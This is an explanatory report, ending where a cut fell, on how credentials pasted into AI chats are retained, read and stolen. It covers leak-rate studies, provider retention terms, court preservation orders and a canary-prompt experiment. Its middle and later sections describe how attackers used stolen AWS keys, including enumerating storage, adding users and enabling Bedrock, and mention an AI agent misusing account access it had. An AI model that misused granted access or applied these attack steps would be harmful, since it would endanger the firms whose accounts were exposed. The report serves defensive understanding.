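Moore (2026), in *'The risks of AI spread faster'*, reported that workers were giving logins and even passwords to AI. The report was based on *Misplaced Trust*, a survey of 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 workers in the United States, Britain and France by Dashlane, which sells a password manager. Dashlane's main figure, given in *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026), is that 72% of businesses had a security incident in the past year "related to AI agents' credentials or access".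 That description would seem to include an agent misusing an account it was allowed to use, even if nobody had pasted a password into a chat. The 72% is about managing agents, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of firms whose staff paste passwords.

### Public collections of chats

Academic researchers have no product to sell, but they can study only published conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines the 82,843 conversations in WildChat in which ChatGPT wrote code. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

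The researchers first searched for text resembling an API key, which left 1,380 conversations. Many of the strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had put in for the user to replace. The researchers trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders, which narrowed the set to 209 conversations. They then read those and found real secrets in 111. In 84 of those 111, the user had supplied the secret.

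That is about one coding conversation in 1,000. Some users pasted the same key into several conversations, so the 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not publish the list because some of the keys still worked.

The search probably missed a good deal. It looked for labels such as `SECRET`, and the classifier learned to treat random-looking strings as real and simple words as placeholders. It might well have caught the AWS key on line 2 of the sample log, but it probably would have missed `autumn26` on line 6, which has no label and looks like a word. The sample also excluded conversations in which someone pasted a log and got advice in plain English, with no code. The users had chosen a publicly accessible research chatbot, and many may not have been at work.

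The classifier was 99.7% accurate on artificial test data, but only about half of the real conversations it kept contained a real secret. A monitoring company that reports its detector's results without checking them by hand could be overcounting by a similar amount.

No comparable academic count exists for customer records. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, but people were mostly writing about themselves. It also reported that tools for detecting personal information are limited, and those limits must affect the commercial figures too.

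*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) comes closer to incident response. It describes 26 million prompts that security practitioners sent through an open-source agent over 14 months. It reports that they "routinely paste live credentials", along with the names of production servers, and that they accept the risk to stay competitive. But its evidence that practitioners know their prompts are logged seems to be that the project's documentation discloses it. Logging is on by default, so those who haven't read the documentation may not know.

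An automatic classifier labelled 36.4% of the prompts offensive and 4.4% defensive, and many of the credentials may belong to practice machines or to systems that the user had permission to attack. The word "authorization" appears 495,000 times, but it could just as easily refer to permission for a test as to the header that often carries a token. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that practitioners should run security models on their own premises, and he works for Alias Robotics, which makes such models. His data strongly suggest that security expertise doesn't stop people from pasting credentials, but they don't show how often defenders do so while handling a breach.

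### What secret scanning adds

GitGuardian sells secret scanning, an automatic search of text or code for strings that look like credentials. Each year the company scans the code that developers publish on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) during 2025.

GitGuardian describes this as a 34% increase, but Kenney and colleagues quote its previous report as finding 23.8 million secrets in 2024, which would make the increase 21%. GitGuardian appears to have revised the 2024 total down, since the new report's chart shows about 21 million. Commits grew by 43%, faster than secrets on either calculation, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit.

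GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Dividing all the secrets by all 1.94 billion commits gives the 1.5%, so these rates seem to be secrets per hundred commits, which would mean a single commit with ten keys counts ten times.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent causes the leaks. People who use it may be newer to programming, build more software that needs keys for AI services, or make longer commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, because a developer still decides what to publish. The 3.2% also covers only keys in published code, so it leaves out keys that developers paste into Claude Code but never publish, and it can include keys that were already in a file and never pasted.

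GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets on public GitHub in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI tools to databases and other systems. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. Database addresses like the one on line 6 of the sample log made up 14% of the working secrets. Some of the people who leaked keys were following popular set-up guides, which often include instructions to put keys directly into these files.

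Public commits are a weak proxy for private chats. People publish code deliberately, often after a review, while pasting into a chat takes a second and nobody else checks it. Logs contain session tokens and customer records, which programmers have little reason to write into code. Public code also comes from hobbyists and students as well as companies. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories but only 5.6% of public ones, and an engineer at work is more likely to be copying from an internal one. Most importantly, scanning GitHub can't produce a rate per prompt, because it doesn't measure how many prompts people sent.

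GitGuardian's data from inside companies are more relevant. About 28% of the leaks it detected there were only in collaboration tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and another 4% were in both those tools and code. GitGuardian calls each leak an "incident", but the term does not refer to an outage. The company says people often share secrets in these tools during urgent troubleshooting and incident response, because a colleague needs access quickly. This explanation is plausible and fits what Cloudflare found in its support cases, but GitGuardian does not report how many of the leaks happened during an outage.

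### A firm of 1,000 engineers

Even a rate of one in 3,800 matters when many people are sending prompts. Suppose a firm has 1,000 engineers who each send 20 prompts per working day, with five prompts to a conversation and 220 working days a year. The firm then sends 20,000 prompts a day in 4,000 conversations. The figure of 20 prompts is an assumption, and halving it would halve every result below. The calculation also assumes that nothing blocks the credentials before they leave the firm.

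| Rate applied to the firm | Per working day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security, all tools: one credential in 3,800 prompts | 5 | 1,200 |
| Harmonic Security, coding tools: one in 260 prompts | 77 | 17,000 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues: 84 in 82,843 coding conversations | 4 | 900 |
| LayerX: 0.94% of conversations, including those with only IP addresses | 38 | 8,300 |

The first row, from a vendor's monitoring of office staff, is surprisingly close to the third, from academics reading public chats, but this may be a coincidence. The first row is probably too low for engineers, who handle more credentials than most office workers.

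Many of these credentials would be repeats or would no longer work. In WildChat, 84 conversations contained 34 different keys, and GitGuardian could confirm that only 8.8% of the secrets in MCP files were valid. Adjusting the first row for both leaves about 40 different working credentials a year, or nearly one every working week. This probably underestimates how many would work, because GitGuardian can't test every type of secret and many leaked ones stay valid for years.

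### Incidents compared with ordinary days

No one has published how often credentials and customer data appear in prompts during incidents alongside the rate on ordinary days. The data to work it out probably exist, since monitoring companies could record when each prompt was sent, and many employers keep a timeline of every outage and who responded to it. A study could compare the prompts engineers send during incidents with those they send at the same hour in quiet weeks. It would need to report the number of prompts separately from the share containing a credential, because an outage could raise either.

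The share of credential leaks that comes from incidents affects where an employer should concentrate. The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a prompt sent during an incident were ten times as likely to contain a credential as any other. If incidents accounted for 2% of a company's prompts, they would produce about 17% of its leaks, and most leaks would still come from ordinary work. If an on-call team sent 10% of its prompts during incidents, those prompts would produce just over half of the team's leaks.

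## How long do AI providers keep a pasted secret, and who may read it?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep a log pasted into an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account until the user deletes the chat, and for up to 30 days afterward. They usually keep a log sent through their APIs for about 30 days. In several exceptional cases, they keep logs longer, some of them for years. People who may read the log include the engineer's employer, contractors who rate the assistant's answers and, if a court orders it, lawyers in a dispute unrelated to the engineer.

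The evidence comes from court orders, journalism and the providers' published descriptions of their own practices, and it concerns chats in general. Neither company's terms treat outage logs differently from other text, and customers have no practical way to check that a deletion took place.

### Terms by product

Retention (how long a provider stores prompts and answers) depends mostly on which product the engineer used. It could be the engineer's own personal account, a business workspace that the employer owns, pays for and administers, or the API, which is a direct connection for programs. An employer might use the API to build its own troubleshooting bot.

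When a user deletes a chat on a personal account, OpenAI and Anthropic both remove it from their systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. In ChatGPT, the deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. A "temporary" chat never appears in the history but can stay on OpenAI's systems for 30 days.

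OpenAI lets personal users opt out of having their data used for training, while Anthropic told its personal users that they would have to choose whether to allow this in order to keep using Claude. For business customers, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises no training on their data by default, and Anthropic makes a similar promise.

The table shows the terms in late 2026. Its oldest entries, the 90-day minimum and administrators' access to chats, date from May 2026. OpenAI last revised the page that gives the 90-day minimum on 29 May. Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot have separate terms, so engineers who use them can't rely on the periods in the table.

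| Product | Used for training by default | Normal storage | Storage after deletion | Main exceptions | Who else may read or export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies, security, law | Contractors who rate answers |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No | Until deletion; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | Up to 30 days | Law; possibly prevention of harm | Enterprise administrators |
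| OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until deletion | Depends on the feature | Law, prevention of harm | OpenAI staff, by implication |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | The user must choose | Until deletion; de-identified training copies up to 5 years | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats 2 years, feedback 5 years, law | People who review chats to improve the models |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise | No | Until deletion | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats 2 years, feedback 5 years, law | Not specified in the general retention terms |
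| Anthropic API | No | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for the newest models | Stored files stay until the customer deletes them | Flagged content 2 years, feedback 5 years, law | Not specified in the general retention terms |

OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) gives the 90-day minimum, which is a problem for an employer that wants logs deleted quickly. If the shop in the sample log sets the shortest limit and an engineer pastes the log on 1 March, the chat stays in the workspace until the end of May unless someone deletes it sooner. OpenAI may then take another 30 days to erase it.

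### What the exceptions mean for the sample log

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to check for misuse, and these logs may include the full prompt and answer. If an engineer pasted an AWS key into a troubleshooting bot built on the API, the key could end up in these logs even if the bot saved nothing. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. It also offers some customers a version of these logs that its staff don't read, which implies that staff may read the ordinary ones.

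The bot's designer can also lengthen retention by accident, because some features of OpenAI's API store data so that a program can return to it later. One common way of requesting an answer stores it for at least 30 days unless the program turns storage off. Another feature saves whole conversations until someone deletes them. Two bots that use the same model could therefore keep the same log for different lengths of time.

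If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* applies the same periods to business customers. A chat about a failing checkout is unlikely to be flagged. The risk is higher for an engineer investigating a break-in, who may well paste the intruder's commands or malicious code and ask what it does. If the system wrongly flags that chat as an attack, Anthropic can keep any passwords in it for up to two years.

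**De-identified copies.** When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI doesn't promise to erase any copy it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. If the user later deletes the chat, Anthropic won't use it for future training, but the text remains in models already trained on it and in training runs already under way.

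De-identification protects the person who wrote the chat better than it protects the contents of a pasted log. Removing the engineer's name from the sample log would leave the AWS key in it. The log also identifies its owner even when it isn't linked to an account, because line 8 contains the shop's internal network name and line 5 contains Dana Reed's email address. Both companies also try to filter out sensitive content, with limits described below.

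When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, Anthropic stores the data connected with that feedback for five years. According to a clause of its privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, this includes the entire related conversation. If the engineer pastes the sample log, asks nineteen follow-up questions and clicks thumbs up on the last answer, Anthropic also keeps the log from the first message, even if the last answer mentions no credentials. The shop's long-term AWS key in that log could still work when the five years end.

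**Attached files.** During an outage, attaching a log is often easier than pasting it. ChatGPT can save an attached file to a separate library, and deleting the chat doesn't delete that copy. A file added to a shared project stays until somebody deletes the file or the project, or until the employer's retention period ends. An engineer who deletes only the chat may therefore leave the complete log in storage.

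**Administrators' exports.** ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline* recorded a change to OpenAI's enterprise terms in May 2026 that lets workspace administrators view, export and delete any user's conversations. The shop's administrators could therefore read the engineer's chat, including credentials for systems they can't otherwise access. They could also export the chat to the shop's own archive, and OpenAI's 30-day deletion would not remove that copy. This access is also useful to employers, who can search for keys that staff have pasted.

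ConductAtlas also recorded a new right for OpenAI to keep deleted workspace chats longer to prevent harm. However, the clause it quotes from July still mentions only legal requirements. The change may cover only some of the workspace products, so a customer would need to check its own contract.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also suspend deletion. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve records it would normally have erased. This obligation to keep possible evidence is called a legal hold. Willison noted at the time, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, that the order included temporary chats and the answers that paying customers received through the API.

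OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected products as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API for customers without a zero data retention agreement. Team was a paid business plan, so a business account did not guarantee an exemption. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them that it could preserve.

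Suppose an engineer with a Plus account pasted the sample log on 2 June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening. OpenAI would normally have erased it by early July. Under the order, it would instead have kept the chat in a separate system, where only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The engineer would have seen no sign of this, because the chat still disappeared from the history.

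OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it reported that it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. The set probably starts in April because chats users had deleted in the month before the order had not yet been erased. OpenAI also said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

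The plaintiffs also sought a sample of chats to read, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). Wang found that OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk, given that a protective order already restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the logs.

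OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and said the plaintiffs conceded this. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million would be relevant. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI later said it had complied (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*).

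Some of those conversations very likely contained credentials originally. At the rate that Harmonic Security, a leak-prevention vendor, found in office prompts, 20 million conversations would contain more than 5,000 credentials even if each had only one prompt. The number could be much lower, since many people use ChatGPT outside work and OpenAI removed an unknown share of the credentials before handing over the logs.

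In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs of answers can also expose secrets, since an answer may repeat what the engineer pasted.

The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and misdescribed large stores of chats that it had already de-identified and could search. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), puts one alleged store at about 78 million conversations, assembled before the Times sued. According to the same report, OpenAI had redacted the 20 million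 logs so heavily that the court called them unusable.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI accuses the Times of invading the privacy of OpenAI's users. If the store of 78 million exists as described, it would be a large example of de-identified copies that remain after a user deletes the original. If the report of heavy redaction is right, that would help protect anyone whose password was in the sample. As of 2 November, the case was still awaiting a ruling on whether it could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

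A different court has gone further and ordered chats made public. In lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations confidential (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, gives 8 December as the release date. The judge allowed narrow redactions of weapon-making instructions and some identifying details.

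An engineer's checkout log has almost no chance of becoming evidence about a crime. It had a far better chance of being in the sample of 20 million chats, which included people with no part in the lawsuit. But the few lawyers and experts who could read that sample were under a court's restrictions, so they are less of a danger to the shop than a thief would be. The preservation order's effect on deletion matters more in practice, because for more than four months OpenAI could not keep its usual promise to delete chats.

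Deleting a chat from the provider also doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. The Washington Post reviewed court cases and reported in the Daily Herald that investigators often got chatbot transcripts by searching people's devices. An engineer's laptop may likewise still hold text copied from the chat in a note or a downloaded file.

### People who read chats to improve the model

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. 404 Media, the news site where Cox works, had seen instruction guides, internal messages and users' prompts. The contractors' work is separate from OpenAI's publicly announced safety checks, in which people review a chat because a user seems to be planning violence.

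A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real prompt, which can include the whole conversation. They then summarise what they think the user wanted, and rate and criticise several of ChatGPT's answers. The aim is to make its replies more helpful and less flattering. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew about this, and some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

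OpenAI replied that it removes personal information before the prompts reach the contractors, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where they live. In its guide, OpenAI tells contractors to report any personal information they come across.

The filtering depends on a model called Privacy Filter, which labels sensitive strings so that software can mask them. OpenAI has released a public version and uses an adapted one internally. The public version recognises eight kinds of text, including "secret", which covers passwords and API keys. In OpenAI's own tests, it found 98% of the personal details in a standard collection. It did much worse on some specialised material, with a combined accuracy score of 54%, but further training by OpenAI raised that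 score to 96%.

Such a filter should easily catch the sample log's AWS keys and Dana Reed's email address. It could miss `autumn26` for the same reason the WildChat search probably would have. The internal server name doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight categories. OpenAI cautions that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, which are common in server logs. The published scores don't measure how often the internal version misses a password in a real chat.

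Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Since both companies use review for this purpose, the reviewers presumably work mainly with personal accounts whose owners allow it, and shouldn't have access to an employer's workspace by default. Pasting a log into a personal account would therefore be riskier than pasting it into the employer's workspace, particularly if the engineer never checked the account's training setting.

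Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over these practices. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their claim that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. A court would have to decide whether the settings and terms amounted to consent.

### What zero data retention promises

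Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual or technical setting under which a provider agrees not to store prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as "a clear promise" that the company keeps neither after processing a request. OpenAI's staff can't review the content, and the company doesn't train on it unless the customer opts in. If the sample log were pasted under ZDR, OpenAI would receive the text and the model would answer, but OpenAI would have no chat to delete, hand to a contractor or preserve for a court.

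Few on-call engineers can choose zero retention for themselves, because OpenAI offers it only to businesses that use the API and get its approval first. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) confirms that it doesn't apply to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. The closest option on a personal account is a temporary chat, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days.

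Even with approval, storage features such as saved conversations and uploaded files still keep data. OpenAI may also keep an encrypted record of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to answer repeated requests faster. If the shop's bot passes the log to another company's tool, that company's terms apply to its copy. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because it has a legal duty to report them, but this shouldn't affect an ordinary screenshot of an error message.

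Anthropic offers a similar arrangement to approved API customers. It can include Claude Code, but it excludes the ordinary Claude for Work chat unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. A firm could therefore truthfully tell its staff that it has zero retention with Anthropic while Claude for Work still saves all their conversations. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety checks and may store content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

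### How the newest models changed the promise

In 2026, both companies concluded that checking each request separately was no longer enough for their most capable models, because an attacker can spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests. An OpenAI manager quoted by Axios gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A monitoring system can connect the two only if it has a record of the first conversation.

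On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. It has since extended the rule to the models' successors. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the safeguards for customers who had to give up zero retention. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud company.

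In August, OpenAI's post on frontier models previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests while the content stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. When the automated checks find something, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity but not the text. The customer investigates and decides whether to send OpenAI more.

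Requests selected by a safety check or a random sample are still stored, though, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's instructions. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days, and the customer must not delete them early. OpenAI keeps an index of where they are. Convective dates the start of the rollout to 22 September 2026.

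If the system selected the request with the sample log, the shop would have an encrypted copy of its AWS key in its own storage for a month. That is much better than a readable copy at another company, but it is still one more copy that the shop has to protect and that a court could order it to keep.

OpenAI's API terms, as of late November, also let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. Under one replacement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content encrypted on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under the other, Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Either way, OpenAI could end up holding a copy of content from a customer that chose zero retention to prevent that,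 and a legal hold could then apply to the copy.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and alerts the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The offer doesn't include the more restricted Mythos models.

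Zero retention, the setting that kept API customers' data out of the preservation order, is still the strongest of those described here. But a firm that relies on it needs to know which products, models and features its agreement covers. The firm also has to trust the provider, because it can't see from outside whether the provider stored anything. The agreement also doesn't cover copies in the firm's own bot, its tickets or the engineer's browser.

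### Why deleting the chat does not revoke the key

A pasted key still works after the engineer deletes the chat. OpenAI or Anthropic starts removing its copy of the text, but AWS checks the key against its own records and isn't notified of the deletion. The key on lines 1 and 2 keeps working until someone at the shop disables it, and the database accepts `autumn26` until someone changes the password there.

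Deletion is still worthwhile because it removes the log from the visible history, where anyone who gets into the engineer's account could read it, and usually starts the 30-day period. The shop can do little about Dana Reed's email address beyond reducing the number of copies.

Waiting 30 days is far too long for a working credential, since the intruder in the Okta case needed only 30 minutes. If an intruder had copied the shop's key before the engineer deleted the chat, only revoking the key would make that copy useless.

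## Have secrets in prompts been stolen and used?

During 2026, attackers copied prompts from inside at least three inference providers and tried to use the AWS keys they found there, sometimes within hours. Researchers had planted those keys as bait, so nobody lost anything through them. But the same systems were handling real customers' prompts, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

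Most of the evidence comes from one experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company, and the rest from AI companies' accounts of their own breaches. None of it is about outages, and it covers routers and lesser-known providers much better than the ChatGPT or Claude account that an employer buys directly.

### How Dragos planted the bait

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt contained a unique web link and canary credentials, like those watchTowr left on the code-formatting sites. The bait included AWS keys, server passwords and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The AWS keys worked, but only on empty accounts that recorded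 every attempt to use them.

Dragos put each secret in one prompt and sent that prompt to one provider. When somebody tried a key, the researchers could look up which prompt it was in, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting. Nobody can guess an AWS key, so whoever tried one must have read it somewhere. In principle, a thief could have read it in Dragos's own list of keys, but a thief with the whole list would have had no reason to try only the keys sent to certain providers.

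A stolen key shows which route leaked the prompt, but a route can include several companies. Moore's team therefore built what he called "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains the team's two methods. Each request included a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. A router that gets an error from the next company wraps it in its own error message, so the final message shows the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

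The method undercounts thefts because it misses anyone who copies a prompt but never uses the bait. A thief who wanted only customer records could take Dana Reed's email address from the sample log and never try the AWS key.

The experiment doesn't give a risk per prompt either. In the largest theft, attackers took a couple of hundred keys, about one for every 10,000 prompts in the study. That rate mostly reflects how many prompts Dragos happened to send to the breached provider while the attacker was copying them.

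### Attackers inside three providers

In the largest theft, in late October, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker tested some of the stolen AWS keys within hours, listed the accounts' storage, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords and settings, and tried to add new users to keep their access.

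The keys were used for tens of thousands of AWS API calls, roughly a hundred or more per key. The searches found nothing because the accounts were empty. In the shop's account, the same searches might have found credentials that nobody had pasted into a prompt.

The attacker also tried to switch on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, and to create keys for it. Someone who succeeds can run models at the account owner's expense. Thieves who get AWS keys in other ways also want access to Bedrock. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) left canary AWS keys in files on decoy web servers, and a thief tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds. The thief got those keys by running a script against web servers, not from prompts, so an engineer who pastes a key into a chat may have more or less time than that.

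Dragos found breaches at two other providers, and the earliest of the three breaches dates from mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. One attacker seems to have been inside two of them at once, because someone working from a single rented server used secrets sent to one alongside secrets sent to the other. On 1 November that attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for breaking into systems, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked.

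Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies rightly points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. An attacker reading a detailed log of incoming traffic might have obtained the same requests.

### Resellers who read the traffic

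Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI inference, the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Some sellers listed models cheaply, logged the requests they received and read them. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

One thief, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them on Dragos's test servers, typing each login attempt by hand. The same machine then tested several of the planted AWS keys. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that no person seemed to be involved when thieves tested the secrets, but a person plainly made the login attempts from France. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for keeping secrets out of prompts.

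One of the keys tested in France had gone through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. Its customers had no way of knowing that a stranger at home might receive their prompts. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt, so some customers couldn't be sure what text the model received.

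Dragos did not name the marketplace or say that it belonged to OpenRouter, a large router. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos*, a German report on the study, that according to Dragos, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A seller who runs models on someone else's AWS account pays nothing for computing and can undercut honest competitors.

### The lab that opened the links

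The third finding is that, between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab that Dragos's post did not name opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so asking for privacy evidently did not reduce the chance that the lab would open a link.

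The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models. A program on another cloud service also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to this lab's models.

Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified the company as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It deleted the recorded links and switched off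 the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed.

The explanation is possible, because security software often opens links to check for malware, but the timing is odd. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter told customers that test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours later. A check that late wouldn't protect anyone in the conversation, although a system working through old logs might take that long. The explanation also fits the attempts to download code repositories less well, since checking a link for malware doesn't require copying the project behind it.

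Even a record of links can contain a password. Line 6 of the sample log is a database address that includes the password `autumn26`. Software that collects every kind of address, not just web addresses, would save that password along with the server's name. An emailed login link would be worse, because software that opened it might be logged in as the customer.

In one case, people as well as software had the link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, it had been opened on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had the rest from a stored copy. They may have been staff looking into Dragos's complaint, which would be less sinister, but under a promise not to store the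 prompt, there should have been nothing for them to find. Dragos concluded that they were reading the whole prompt, but if this provider was MiniMax, they could also have found the link in a log containing only links.

### Why the privacy setting did not help

Suppose the shop has built its own troubleshooting bot, which sends the sample log through a router with ZDR switched on. The router selects a provider that has promised not to store prompts, but it has no access to the provider's systems to verify this. The provider receives the complete log in readable form. If it passes the request on to the lab that made the model, the lab also receives the complete log, even though it has no agreement with the shop.

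Each company in the chain could require the next one to keep the same promise. The shop would then depend on every company, including any it has never heard of, to obey the requirement and pass it on. Moore advises customers to choose the providers behind a router themselves and test whether the privacy settings change where requests go.

A customer can also pick the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, turning off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not providers that only store them. A separate setting controls whether providers that may store data can be used, and it allows them by default.

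Zero data retention covers only what the provider stores, so it does little against an attacker who copies requests as they arrive. Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." If Dragos is right about the October theft, the attacker had the keys before the provider had stored anything it could delete.

In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Attackers may have intercepted them in transit, or the providers may have stored them despite the setting. The customer's data was exposed either way, but a provider broke its promise only if it stored the requests.

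### What OpenRouter and the providers did

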